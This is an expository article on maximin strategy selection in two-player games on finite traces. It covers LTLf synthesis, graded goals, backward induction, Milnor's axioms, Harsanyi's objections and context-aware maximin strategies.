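# Maximin and its refinements: choosing a strategy in two-player games on finite traces

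## Games on finite traces and the guaranteed value

In a game on finite traces, two players, an agent and an environment, take turns moving. Play stops after finitely many steps, and the complete record of moves, called the trace, receives a value. A designer chooses the agent's strategy. The environment represents whatever the designer does not control, such as an opponent, a customer, or a machine that sometimes fails. Under the maximin rule, the designer picks a strategy whose worst possible value is at least as high as that of any other strategy.

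Game theorists have studied such games for over a century, usually with chess as the example. The games are also used in program synthesis, which tries to derive a program automatically from a statement of what it must achieve. Church posed that problem for digital circuits in 1957, and Pnueli and Rosner studied it in 1989 for programs that run forever. *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) extended it to tasks that finish. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) then added goals that a play can meet to varying degrees, which makes maximin relevant.

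### How a play runs

Camacho and colleagues use a household example. A robot has to vacuum a living room and a bedroom, the cat is always in exactly one of the two, and the robot must not vacuum a room while the cat is in it. The game is described by variables that are true or false. The agent controls some of them ("vacuum the bedroom now") and the environment controls the rest ("the cat is in the bedroom", "the bedroom is clean"). The environment controls cleanliness because the game follows an idea from automated planning, in which the robot chooses an action and the world determines the effect, under rules such as "a room that the robot has just vacuumed is clean at the next step". In each round both players set their variables, and those settings form one step of the trace.

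A history is the list of moves so far in an unfinished play. A strategy is a rule that gives the agent's next move after every history. Papers on synthesis usually write a strategy as a function of the environment's moves alone, since those moves and the strategy determine the agent's earlier moves.

Camacho and colleagues let the agent decide when the play ends. The agent has a signal named "end", and a rule counts as a strategy only if it raises the signal exactly once, whatever the environment does. Earlier definitions had no such signal, and the agent won if any initial part of the play satisfied the goal. For goals that are simply met or not met, the agent can guarantee the same goals under both definitions. The signal matters more for graded goals, because a play might be worth 0.3 at one stopping point and 0.7 at another, and the signal determines which value counts. *The Temporal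 Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (Jacobs, Pérez and Schlehuber-Caissier, 2023) made a similar choice for SYNTCOMP, the competition for synthesis tools. Its controllers emit an "alive" signal and drop it when the task is done.

Because the robot controls when the play ends, it can also satisfy a poorly specified goal without doing what the designer intended. The household rules never force the cat to leave a dirty room, so the designer might require only that if the cat leaves each room at some point, both rooms get cleaned. Camacho and colleagues point out that the robot can satisfy this conditional by ending the play on its first move. In a one-step trace the cat has been in only one place, so the "if" part is false and the conditional holds trivially. To prevent this, they evaluate the assumption about the cat over an infinite continuation of the play, and only the robot's goal over the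 finite trace.

Papers differ on who moves first within a round. In Camacho and colleagues' version, the environment moves and the agent replies. The agent moves first in Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues' *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) and in most later work, and *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) cites planning as the precedent for this order. De Giacomo and Vardi's paper uses both orders. Their definition of a strategy lets the agent's move depend on the environment's move in the same round, but their solution procedure makes the agent commit first.

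The order of moves affects what the agent can guarantee. *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011) gives a small example in which the environment controls a signal r, the agent controls a signal g, and the goal is for g to be on at exactly the steps where r is on. The agent can copy r if it sees r first, but if it moves first it has to guess, and the environment can make every guess wrong. Engineers call the two kinds of strategy Mealy machines (environment first) and Moore machines (agent first). Jacobs and colleagues note that a Mealy machine can achieve everything a Moore machine can, but the converse fails.

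### Stating the goal

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, is a language for writing down what should happen over the course of a play. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". For a trace of n steps, read from step i:

- "eventually p" (written ◇p) holds if p is true at some step from i to n;
- "always p" (□p) holds if p is true at every step from i to n;
- "next p" (○p) holds if step i is not the last one and p is true at step i + 1.

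The robot's goal is then ◇(clean(LR) ∧ clean(BR)), which means that the living room and the bedroom are both clean at some step before the play ends. The end of the trace is a deadline for "eventually", which has no deadline over infinite traces. Finiteness also affects "next". At the last step, "next p" is false for every p, so "not next p" is true there but "next not p" is false.

A goal of this kind is either met or missed, and in the household the robot cannot guarantee it, because the cat may settle in a dirty room and stay there. A designer would still prefer one clean room to none. Camacho and colleagues express such preferences in LTLf[F], a language from Almagor, Boker and Kupferman that gives each formula a value between 0 and 1 on each trace. F is a set of functions, chosen to suit the application, that combine the values of smaller formulas into one. Their example is a weighted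 sum, with weight 0.3 on cleaning the living room and 0.7 on cleaning the bedroom. A trace has value 0.3 if the robot cleans only the living room, 0.7 if it cleans only the bedroom, 1 if it cleans both, and 0 if it cleans neither.

F can also be the minimum, maximum, product or average. The values can reward timing too. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (2016), which uses the original, infinite-trace version of the language, scores the response to a request at 1 if there is a grant in both of the next two cycles, 2/3 if only in the first, and 1/3 if only in the second. A formula of length k can take at most 2^k different values, so there is always a lowest value among the traces a strategy can produce and a highest guarantee among all strategies.

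### Guaranteed value and maximin

Write value(π) for the value of a finished trace π. The guaranteed value of a strategy σ is

gv(σ) = the minimum of value(π) over all finished traces π that σ can produce,

where the traces differ only in what the environment does. A strategy σ is a maximin strategy if

gv(σ) ≥ gv(σ′) for every strategy σ′,

and the maximin value of the game is the number that such a strategy guarantees. Camacho and colleagues use the names "best guaranteed value" and "bgv-optimal" for the same two notions.

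The maximin strategy guarantees a value but not how the agent will achieve it. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose goals are to visit five rooms, all of equal value. One path always leads to Room 1. The other leads to a switch, controlled by the environment, that determines whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. If the designer must promise particular rooms in advance, the first path is better, because only Room 1 can be promised. But the formula above counts the rooms actually visited, so the maximin strategy takes the second path, which guarantees two rooms whichever way the switch is set.

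### Backward induction

To find the maximin value of a small game, start from the finished plays and work back to the beginning. Give every history h a number v(h) as follows:

- if the play is over, v(h) is the value of the trace;
- if it is the agent's turn, v(h) is the maximum of v over the histories that the agent's possible moves lead to;
- if it is the environment's turn, v(h) is the minimum of v over the histories that its possible moves lead to.

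The number at the start is the maximin value. Suppose the game has two moves: the cat picks a room and stays there, then the robot either vacuums the other room or quits. If the cat picks the bedroom, the robot can get 0.3 by vacuuming or 0 by quitting, so that history is worth 0.3. If the cat picks the living room, the robot can get 0.7 or 0, so that history is worth 0.7. The cat moves first, so the start is worth the smaller of the two values, 0.3.

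The same numbers have a meaning for the environment. By always taking a move that attains the minimum, it can hold the agent down to v(h) from any history, however cleverly the agent plays. So the most that the agent can secure equals the least to which the environment can confine it, and it makes no difference to the value which side announces its strategy first. (The order of single moves within a round is another matter, as the r and g example showed.)

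Many textbooks credit backward induction to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 article on chess. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, examined the German original and found no backward induction in it. Zermelo mainly asked how quickly a player in a winning position can force the win, and his proof relied on repeated positions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern seem to have given the first proof by backward induction in game theory, in 1944.

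The agent's strategies so far have been pure, meaning that they fix a definite move after each history. A mixed strategy chooses some moves at random. Players need to randomize in rock-paper-scissors because both choose at once and a predictable player loses. Randomizing doesn't help when players alternate moves and both see every move. Suppose the agent can choose between two moves that lead to histories worth 0.3 and 0.7. Choosing between them at random gives an average of the two values, which is less than the 0.7 it would get by choosing the second move. The agent also gains nothing from being unpredictable, because the environment sees the chosen move before it replies.

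The r and g game shows how much depends on visibility. If the agent sets g first and the environment sees it, tossing a coin for g achieves nothing. If both had to choose unseen, a fair coin would produce a match half the time, which no pure strategy can promise. (Even then the worst single outcome would still be a mismatch. The coin improves the average, and the guaranteed value as defined above does not involve averages.)

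Backward induction has to start from finished plays. Any one strategy produces them, because it ends against every behaviour of the environment. The environment also has finitely many moves at each step, so by König's lemma (1927) the plays that the strategy allows have a maximum length. But no single maximum holds for all strategies. A robot might wait ten rounds for the cat to leave the bedroom, or ten thousand, so the full game tree goes on forever.

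### From a formula to a reachability game

Solving the game requires only the information in a history that matters to the goal, not the whole history. De Giacomo and Vardi turn the LTLf goal into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time and is in an accepting state exactly when the trace so far satisfies the goal. The two players' moves determine how the automaton changes state. The agent wins if it can steer the automaton into an accepting state, so this is a reachability game.

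To solve it, one grows the set of winning states outwards from the accepting ones. For a set E of states, let Pre(E) contain every state from which the agent has a move such that, for every move of the environment, the next state lies in E. Then

Win₀ = the accepting states, and Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ together with Pre(Winᵢ).

Winᵢ contains the states from which the agent can force a win within i rounds. The procedure stops when a round adds no new states, and the agent can guarantee the goal if and only if the initial state is in the set by then. The agent moves first in this version. If the environment moves first, as in Camacho and colleagues' paper, the condition in Pre becomes "for every move of the environment the agent has a reply". Schwalbe and Walker report that László Kalmár had already characterised winning positions in 1928–29 as the smallest set closed under essentially this step.

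The same computation also yields the agent's strategy. As Zhu and colleagues explain, the agent has to pick a move that leads into an earlier layer, from Winᵢ₊₁ to Winᵢ, because if it merely stayed among the winning states, the play could cycle among them forever without reaching an accepting one. This choice depends only on the current state, so the agent needs no further memory of the history. The same is true of the environment when it can win. *On Equilibria in Quantitative Games with Reachability/Safety Objectives* (2012) restates the standard result that, from every position of such a game, one of the two players has a winning strategy that depends only on the current position.

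Graded goals reduce to a series of these games. Camacho and colleagues check the possible values from highest to lowest. For each value b, they test whether the agent can force a trace worth at least b. The first b for which it can is the maximin value, and a winning strategy for the game with that b is a maximin strategy.

A slightly simplified version of the household game has four states: no room clean, only the living room clean, only the bedroom clean, and both clean. In each round, the cat chooses a room and then the robot acts. For b = 1, the target is "both clean", and no other state joins the winning set because the cat can sit in whichever room is still dirty. For b = 0.7, the target also includes "only the bedroom clean", and the cat defeats the robot by staying in the bedroom. For b = 0.3, the target is any state with a clean room, which the robot can reach from the initial state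 in one round by vacuuming the room without the cat. The maximin value is therefore 0.3, as in the two-move tree, although plays in this game can have any length.

Solving the game takes time proportional to the number of states, but the automaton can have doubly exponentially many states in the length of the formula. De Giacomo and Vardi proved the whole problem complete for doubly exponential time, so every algorithm needs that much time in the worst case. Some instances can still be solved in practice. Zhu and colleagues built the first working tool, Syft, in 2017 and found that constructing the automaton was the limiting factor. In *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) split a large goal into its parts and solved a number of instances that other tools could not. Camacho and colleagues show that the total time stays doubly exponential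 when searching over values, because a formula has at most exponentially many of them.

### The three-option game

A smaller game with made-up payoffs is enough to show how the rules for choosing a strategy differ. The agent moves first and picks one of three options.

- Option A ends the play at once with value 3.
- After option B the environment replies. If the reply is hostile, the play ends with value 3. If it is lenient, the agent moves again and may keep 3 or take 6.
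- After option C the environment replies and the play ends, with value 1 if the reply is hostile and 10 if it is lenient.

(To fit the scale of LTLf[F], divide every payoff by ten. No comparison between guaranteed values changes.)

The agent has four ways to play: A, B-keep, B-take and C. Formally, a strategy that starts with A must also include a move for the case where the agent plays B and gets a lenient reply, but no play that starts with A reaches that point. The environment sees the agent's option before it replies, so it may be hostile after B and lenient after C, or the reverse.

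| Strategy | Hostile reply | Lenient reply | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B-keep | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B-take | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Backward induction starts at the agent's second move, where the agent chooses 6 over 3. The environment's reply to B therefore leads to 3 or 6, so B is worth the smaller value, 3. Its reply to C leads to 1 or 10, so C is worth 1. At the start, the agent chooses among moves worth 3, 3 and 1, so the maximin value is 3.

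A, B-keep and B-take each guarantee exactly 3, so all three are maximin strategies. C is not, because a hostile reply reduces its outcome to 1. B-keep qualifies even though it forgoes a 6 that the environment can no longer prevent, because a strategy's guaranteed value depends only on its lowest outcome, and the hostile reply has already set that at 3. A designer who wants to choose among the three needs another rule.

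## The case for maximin

The oldest argument for ranking strategies by their worst outcome comes from zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such a game the designer can assume the environment is hostile, because it gains only by reducing the agent's payoff. John von Neumann worked out the value of these games in 1928. Later arguments for maximin are meant to apply even when the environment is not hostile.

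### Von Neumann's theorem

Von Neumann began by simplifying the game, as Kjeldsen (2001) recounts in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. He treated a strategy as a complete plan for every situation that might arise, so each player makes a single choice without knowing the other's. He replaced dice rolls and card deals with their expected values. The game then becomes a table in which one player picks the row x, the other picks the column y, and the column player pays the row player g(x, y).

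By choosing the best row, the row player can secure max_x min_y g(x, y). The column player can cap the payment at min_y max_x g(x, y). The secured amount never exceeds the cap, but it may fall short of it. In rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 1, no fixed choice secures more than −1 or caps the payment below 1. Von Neumann closed this gap by letting the players randomize. If ξ and η are the probabilities with which they choose rows and columns, and h(ξ, η) is the expected payment, then

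max_ξ min_η h(ξ, η) = min_η max_ξ h(ξ, η).

This equation is the minimax theorem, and the number on both sides is the value of the game. Backward induction showed that the maximin and minimax values are already equal in games on traces.

A maximin strategy therefore guarantees at least the value against any opponent, including one who plays badly or at random. Any other strategy does worse than the value against at least one reply. If both players use optimal strategies, the result is exactly the value, whichever optimal strategies they pick, a property game theorists call interchangeability. Outside zero-sum games, Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone) generally lack this property. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking...* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) points out that if each player follows a different equilibrium, both can end up with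 less than they could have secured alone.

In the three-option game, suppose the environment loses whatever the agent gains. Its only optimal strategy is to be hostile after both B and C, since a lenient reply to B lets the agent take 6 and a lenient reply to C hands it 10. Against that strategy A, B-keep and B-take all end with 3. B-take does better than the other two only if the environment replies leniently to B, which in a zero-sum game is a mistake. (A later section deals with play after such mistakes.)

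A player who expects mistakes still needs a reason to use maximin. The online essay *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* offers one that assumes the opponent will have correct beliefs about whatever strategy the agent adopts and will reply as well as possible. Every strategy then yields exactly its guaranteed value, so an agent that wants the highest payoff will choose a maximin strategy. The argument is valid, but it requires a very well-informed opponent.

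### Decisions without probabilities

Luce and Raiffa observed in 1957 that the uncertainty in a game comes entirely from the other players' decisions. Between 1939 and 1950, Abraham Wald applied maximin to statistics, where the uncertainty is about the world, by treating Nature as the opponent. The statistician chooses a rule for turning data into decisions, Nature chooses the true state of affairs, and the best rule is the one with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Wald conceded that Nature can hardly want to do harm. He suggested only that acting as if it did is not unreasonable when nothing is known about its choice.

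That "as if" needs a defence, and Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), which appeared in print in 1954, provides one. Milnor considered a table whose rows are options and whose columns are states of the world, with no probabilities attached. He asked which rules for ranking the rows meet various requirements, and proved that only maximin meets all seven of these:

- ordering: the rule ranks all the options, without cycles;
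- symmetry: relabelling the options or the states does not affect the ranking;
- strong domination: an option that is better in every state ranks higher;
- continuity: if one option ranks above another in each of a series of tables, it does not rank below it in the table to which the series converges;
- row adjunction: adding an option does not change how the old options rank against each other;
- column duplication: adding a copy of a column changes nothing;
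- convexity: if two options rank equally, a fair coin toss between them is no worse than either.

None of the seven mentions the worst case, yet together they make it the only basis for choosing. Write (1, 10) for an option worth 1 in one state and 10 in the other. By symmetry, (1, 10) and (10, 1) rank equally. Duplicating the second column turns them into (1, 10, 10) and (10, 1, 1), which must still rank equally. But (10, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 10) with the states relabelled, so (1, 10, 10) ranks equally with (1, 1, 10), even though it is good in two states rather than one. The number of good states therefore makes no difference, and only the best and worst outcomes can matter.

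Convexity then implies that the best outcome does not affect an option's rank. The options (1, 1, 10) and (1, 10, 1) rank equally, and a coin toss between them is worth 1, 5.5 and 5.5 in the three states. By convexity, the toss is no worse than either option. It is also no better, because (1, 10, 10) ranks equally with them and is at least as good as the toss in every state. Lowering the best outcome from 10 to 5.5 therefore leaves the rank unchanged. Repeating the step lowers it to 3.25 and then ever closer to 1, so by continuity (1, 10) ranks equally with (1, 1).

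Without convexity, a rule can give some weight to the best outcome. Leonid Hurwicz proposed one that ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst outcomes. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) credits Milnor with characterizing this rule too.

Column duplication matters for games on traces because each column is an environment strategy, and the number of columns depends on how finely the designer describes the environment. Suppose a model distinguishes three lenient replies to C that all end in 10. Laplace's rule, which treats every column as equally likely, averages 1, 10, 10 and 10 and gives C the value 7.75. In a coarser model of the same game, with only one lenient reply, it gives 5.5. Maximin gives C the value 1 in both models.

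Milnor considered ten requirements, and maximin meets nine. It fails column linearity, which requires that adding the same amount to every entry in a column leave the ranking unchanged. Compare A, worth (3, 3), with C, worth (1, 10), where the first number is the payoff if the environment is hostile. Maximin favours A. Now suppose a sponsor pays the agent 5 extra whenever the environment is hostile, whatever the agent does. A becomes (8, 3) and C becomes (6, 10), so maximin favours C. A critic would object that a payment that does not depend on the choice should not affect it. A defender of maximin can answer that the payment works as insurance because it covers the one state in which C was dangerous, and that anyone who cares about the worst case has good reason to respond to that. Minimax regret, a rival rule, meets column linearity but fails row adjunction.

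*Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities*, a set of study notes, also gives a stricter version of convexity that requires indifference between the coin toss and the two options. Maximin fails it, because (0, 10) and (10, 0) each guarantee 0, while the toss has an expected value of 5 in either state. But the stricter version assumes risk neutrality, which a supporter of maximin has no reason to accept.

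### Guarantees in program synthesis

Researchers in program synthesis adopted maximin because a synthesized program has to work in settings its designer has never seen. For a goal that is either met or not, a winning strategy meets the goal however the environment moves. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2016) extended this standard to graded goals by ranking strategies by their worst value, and Camacho and colleagues adapted that definition to finite traces. If the only values are 0 and 1 and the agent can force a win, the maximin strategies are exactly the winning ones.

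The designer also needs little information to use maximin. It requires only the order of the values, and it doesn't require knowing how often the cat makes each movement. In the household example, replacing the weights 0.3 and 0.7 with 0.1 and 0.9 would leave every comparison between guaranteed values unchanged. But a rule that averages values depends on the exact weights, which designers often choose by intuition.

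Camacho and colleagues note that winning strategies almost always depend on some assumption about the environment, such as the rule that a room is clean after the robot vacuums it. But the designer does not have to estimate how likely each permitted behaviour is. The guarantee holds only in environments that satisfy the assumption, and it holds in all of them.

### Computing a maximin strategy

The procedure described earlier tests the possible values of a goal from highest to lowest. It relies on a formula of length k having at most 2^k values, which follows from how formulas are built. A variable has two values. A function that combines two smaller formulas produces at most one value for each pair of theirs, so if they have at most 2^i and 2^j values, the result has at most 2^(i+j). Temporal operators such as "eventually" only select a value that one of the parts already takes.

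For each threshold b, the procedure needs an automaton that accepts exactly the traces worth at least b. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman build it out of guesses. A state of the automaton assigns to every part of the formula the value which that part will have on the rest of the trace, and each step of the trace tests the guess. For "eventually", the test is

g(◇φ) = max{ g(φ), g′(◇φ) },

where g is the guess at the current step and g′ the guess at the next. At the last step nothing remains to wait for, so g(◇φ) must equal g(φ).

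For the robot's weighted goal with b = 0.7, two opening guesses have a value of at least b: that the robot will clean only the bedroom (0.7), or that it will clean both rooms (1). If the robot cleans only the bedroom, the guess of 1 fails at the last step because the living room never became clean, but the guess of 0.7 holds, so the automaton accepts the trace. If the robot cleans nothing, both guesses fail and the automaton rejects the trace.

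An automaton that guesses the future is no use for playing a game, because the environment can always make the guess wrong. So the procedure converts it into a deterministic automaton that tracks every guess that is still possible. There are exponentially many guesses, so there can be doubly exponentially many sets of guesses. The procedure then solves the reachability game on this deterministic automaton as before.

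Assumptions about the environment complicate the last step. Suppose the designer assumes that a signal x will eventually arrive, and the agent's goal is to stay silent until x and then answer it. The agent ends the play after answering x, but if x never comes, the environment has broken the assumption and the agent may wait forever. The agent can therefore win either by finishing with a trace worth at least b or by continuing forever while the assumption stays unfulfilled. Camacho and colleagues solve this as a Büchi game, in which a player has to return to certain states infinitely often. The guarantee has no deadline, because the environment can delay x beyond any fixed number of rounds.

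By Theorem 10 of Camacho and colleagues' paper, the whole search takes at most doubly exponential time, even with such assumptions. An agent that can force a value of at least 0.7 can also force at least 0.3, so a binary search over the sorted values would need to solve only about k games, while the descending search may need to solve 2^k. The worst-case bound would still be doubly exponential, because a single game can take that long.

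### When one bad outcome decides everything

According to Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), maximin was the prevailing view of rational choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, when decision theorists noticed how often it leads to absurd choices. Harsanyi was arguing against John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which hypothetical people use maximin to choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it.

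His main example is a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that starts the next day and requires a flight. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying, however unlikely the crash and however good the Chicago job. It would also rule out crossing a street or driving over a bridge. Harsanyi attributes the problem to a lack of continuity, meaning that an unlikely disaster keeps its full influence on the choice however small its probability. (Milnor's continuity axiom, which maximin satisfies, concerns small changes in payoffs.) Changing the payoffs can produce equally stark cases. In the three-option game, maximin would still select A if C's hostile outcome were raised to 2.99 and its lenient outcome to a million.

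In another of Harsanyi's examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only one dose of an antibiotic. One patient is otherwise healthy and the other is dying of cancer. Under Rawls's principle, the dose goes to the cancer patient, who is worse off. This counts against maximin as a principle of justice, but it has less bearing on the choice of a strategy, where the worst case is a possible outcome rather than a real person.

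The job example does bear on strategies, but one reply is that it misapplies the rule. Plane crashes have known frequencies, and von Neumann replaced such chance events with their expected values before he looked for a maximin strategy. Under his method, the New Yorker would maximize expected utility because he has no opponent. The example is therefore an objection to Wald's extension of maximin to all uncertainty, but not to von Neumann's theorem.

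Designers of synthesized programs cannot always use this reply, because the environment in their games often includes both opponents and accidents. Suppose the robot's vacuum fails once in a thousand uses. If the designer lets the environment decide when the vacuum fails, the environment can make it fail every time. Every strategy then guarantees 0, so every strategy is a maximin strategy, including one that never cleans anything. If the designer assumes instead that the vacuum always works, the analysis ignores a failure that will eventually happen. To avoid both problems, the designer has to treat accidents as chance moves with probabilities.

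Rawls replied instead that maximin is reasonable only when the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with intolerable outcomes. Harsanyi accepts that the rule gives sensible results in some such cases, but argues that expected utility would recommend much the same thing in those cases. In the three-option game, suppose that ending with 1 has utility 0, ending with 3 has utility 9, and ending with 10 has utility 10. A designer who maximizes expected utility then chooses C over A only if the chance of a lenient reply is above 90 percent. Below that, the designer already chooses A, as maximin recommends, without needing a separate rule.

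People still disagree about whether a designer always has usable probabilities. Harsanyi held the Bayesian view that a rational person can assign a probability to any event, even if it is only a rough personal estimate. That seems right for planes and vacuums. It is less convincing for an opponent that adapts, since its past behaviour was a response to other strategies and may change in response to the new one. The case for maximin is strongest here, because the designer has data but no stable frequency to estimate from it.

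### When the opponent is not hostile

Outside zero-sum games, hurting the agent may not serve the opponent's own interests. Even so, several of the most prominent game theorists were reluctant to drop maximin altogether for these games. The game in the table is from *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014). Without the option "trick", it is equivalent to one that Aumann and Maschler discussed in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972). Both players choose at the same time, the row player's payoff comes first, and ε is a small positive number.

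| | a | b | trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | −ε, 0 |
| b | 1, 13 | 5, 1 | −ε, 0 |
| trick | 0, −ε | 0, −ε | 0, 0 |

If the players can choose only a or b, the game has one Nash equilibrium. The row player chooses a with probability 3/4 and the column player with probability 1/2, and their expected payoffs are 3 and 4. The row player's maximin strategy, which chooses a with probability 1/2, guarantees the same expected payoff of 3 whatever the column player does. The equilibrium strategy yields only 2 if the column player chooses b, so it carries a risk without offering a higher payoff in equilibrium. Ismail reports that Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend but thought maximin seemed preferable. Harsanyi had defended maximin for such games in 1966, nine years before his attack on Rawls. Aumann wrote in 1985 that "it is hard to see why the players would use their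 equilibrium strategies".

Ismail then adds the third option, "trick", and the argument for maximin fails. Both a and b lose ε against "trick", so the only strategy that guarantees 0 is to play "trick". Two maximin players now get 0 instead of 3 and 4, each to avoid an arbitrarily small loss that neither has any reason to expect. A column player who expects the row player to mix a and b as before would give up 4 by switching to "trick". The worst case requires an opponent willing to hurt itself to make the agent lose ε.

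The same can happen when the players alternate. Suppose that after option C the environment earns 5 for a lenient reply and nothing for a hostile one. A self-interested environment will be lenient and C will end with 10, yet maximin still excludes C. Camacho and colleagues mention rational synthesis, which uses such information by treating the environment as a rational agent and looking for a Nash equilibrium. The designer must know the environment's preferences to apply it, whereas maximin requires only the agent's own payoffs.

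Playing maximin in a game with common interests does not always lower a player's payoff, either. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct symmetric games in which two maximin players each earn strictly more than two players at a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that whenever one player has at least two actions and the other at least three, there are games in which some pair of maximin strategies gives both players more than any Nash equilibrium does, and that this advantage survives small changes in the payoffs. They compare the payoffs players receive, which can be well above what maximin guarantees. This refutes the claim that maximin always does worse outside zero-sum games, but they do not estimate how often it does better. Their result also assumes that both players use maximin, whereas a designer chooses a strategy for only one.

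Aumann and Maschler's main doubts in 1972 concerned zero-sum games that unfold move by move. Ponssard (1974), in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, illustrates the difficulty with a small poker game. After a large raise, the second player can fold and lose 1, or call and either lose 3 to a high card or win 2 from a low one. Before the deal, the safest strategy for the second player is to call this raise a third of the time. After the raise, that strategy is no longer the safest, because if the first player makes this raise only with a high card, it loses 5/3 on average, while folding loses only 1.

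The problem comes from the hidden card and cannot arise in games on traces. After any history that a strategy can reach, the plays still possible were all possible at the start, so the worst of them is at least as good as the original guarantee.

### A guarantee is not a prediction

Defenders of maximin have the same answer to both objections. A designer who reports that option A guarantees 3 is claiming that A yields at least 3 whether the environment is hostile, lenient or random. The designer isn't predicting that it will be hostile, so Harsanyi's flight and Ismail's trick don't refute the claim.

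This supports the guarantee as a fact about the strategy, but choosing a strategy by its guarantee also assumes that the designer wants the best possible worst-case result. Some designers want something close to that. A designer may have promised a customer a result of at least 2, or may be building a component for a larger system that fails if the result is below 2. Such a designer can't choose C, however unlikely a hostile reply is, because that reply would leave only 1.

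However, a promise of that sort only sets a minimum, and maximin keeps favouring a better worst case after that minimum has been met. If C's hostile outcome were 2.99, C would still meet the promise and could bring 10, but a maximin designer would choose A because its worst case is 0.01 better. The need for guarantees justifies excluding strategies whose worst case is too low, but it does not by itself justify giving up possible gains, however large, for a slightly better worst case.

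Nor can it justify B-keep, because taking the 6 after a lenient reply does not lower the guarantee at all.

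## Maximin after every history

B-keep counts as a maximin strategy because maximin depends only on a strategy's lowest outcome from the start of play. Camacho and colleagues found the same weakness in program synthesis and proposed applying maximin again after each move by the environment.

### A certain 1, thrown away

Their example has one variable for each player. The environment either plays x or doesn't, and the agent then either plays y or doesn't.

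| Environment | Agent plays y | Agent does not play y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 |
| not x | 1 | 0 |

Once the environment plays x, the agent gets 0 whatever it does. If the environment does not play x, the agent can guarantee 1 by playing y. Every strategy has a guaranteed value of 0, because the environment can always play x. So every strategy is a maximin strategy, including one that does not play y when doing so would guarantee 1.

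A single hopeless branch has this effect in a game of any size. Suppose the environment decides whether the robot's battery is charged or dead when play begins. Every strategy then guarantees 0, as in the earlier example of the failing vacuum, so maximin permits a robot that never moves, even when its battery is charged.

### The context-aware rule

For a history h that a strategy σ can reach, write

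gv(σ | h) = the minimum of value(π) over all finished traces π that begin with h and that σ can produce.

A strategy σ is a context-aware maximin strategy if

gv(σ | h) ≥ gv(σ′ | h) for every history h that σ can reach and every strategy σ′ that can also reach h.

Whatever has happened so far, no other way of continuing has a better worst case than following the strategy. Camacho and colleagues call such strategies "strongly bgv-optimal". In their games the environment opens each round, so h ends with an environment move that the agent has not yet answered. If the agent moves first, the start of play is also one of the histories.

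Every context-aware maximin strategy is also an ordinary maximin strategy. If the agent moves first, the condition at the start is the ordinary maximin condition. If the environment moves first, the guarantee at the start is the lowest of the guarantees after each opening move, and a strategy that maximizes each of them also maximizes the lowest.

In the x/y example, playing y after "not x" guarantees 1 and not playing y guarantees 0, so the rule excludes every strategy that doesn't play y after "not x". After x, the agent may do either, since both moves end with 0.

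The rule compares σ only with strategies that can reach the same history, which includes the agent's own earlier moves. It therefore tests how the agent continues from a position, but not whether a different earlier move would have led to a better position.

### Why a better continuation does not lower the guarantee

Improving play after one history might seem to put the original guarantee at risk. It cannot, and the proof takes a few lines. Take a strategy σ and a history h that it can reach. Every play that σ can produce either passes through h or avoids it. Let m be the lowest value among the plays that avoid h. Then

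gv(σ) = min{ m, gv(σ | h) }.

Now let σ* be the strategy that follows σ everywhere except after h, where it continues in a way that guarantees at least as much. The plays that avoid h are the same as before, so m is unchanged, and

gv(σ*) = min{ m, gv(σ* | h) } ≥ min{ m, gv(σ | h) } = gv(σ).

The overall minimum is the minimum of the minimums after each history, so raising one of them cannot lower it. Some of the rules discussed later lack this property. In the x/y example, the improvement does not change the guarantee at the start, which is min{0, 0} = 0 without it and min{0, 1} = 0 with it.

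The argument concerns only guarantees, and a context-aware strategy can still give up the chance of a higher payoff. Suppose that in the three-option game a lenient reply to B offered a further choice between taking 6 and gambling on a last environment move that ends the play with 5 or 100. A strategy that plays B and then gambles can end with 3, 5 or 100. It guarantees 3, so ordinary maximin permits it. The context-aware rule excludes it because, after the lenient reply, gambling guarantees only 5 and taking 6 guarantees more. A designer who accepts maximin only to secure a promised minimum of 3 has no reason to accept that exclusion, since both choices give more than 3. Harsanyi's complaint about caution therefore applies again after every favourable turn of play.

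In the x/y example and in the original three-option game, the excluded strategies have no such compensation. Leaving y off after "not x" gains nothing in any play, and neither does keeping 3 when 6 is available.

### Following the highest threshold still winnable

The proof improves a strategy after one history at a time, but a context-aware strategy must be maximin after every history. Camacho and colleagues construct one in three steps from the threshold games described earlier. The winning region for a threshold b contains the states from which the agent can force a trace worth at least b.

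1. Find the maximin value b*. For every possible value b from b* up to 1, solve the game with threshold b, and store its winning region and a winning strategy.
2. During play, run the automata for all these thresholds in parallel on the same moves.
3. After each move of the environment, find the highest b for which some reply takes that threshold's automaton into its winning region, and reply as the winning strategy for that b does.

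Thresholds below b* are unnecessary, because a strategy that starts with a guarantee of b* never loses it.

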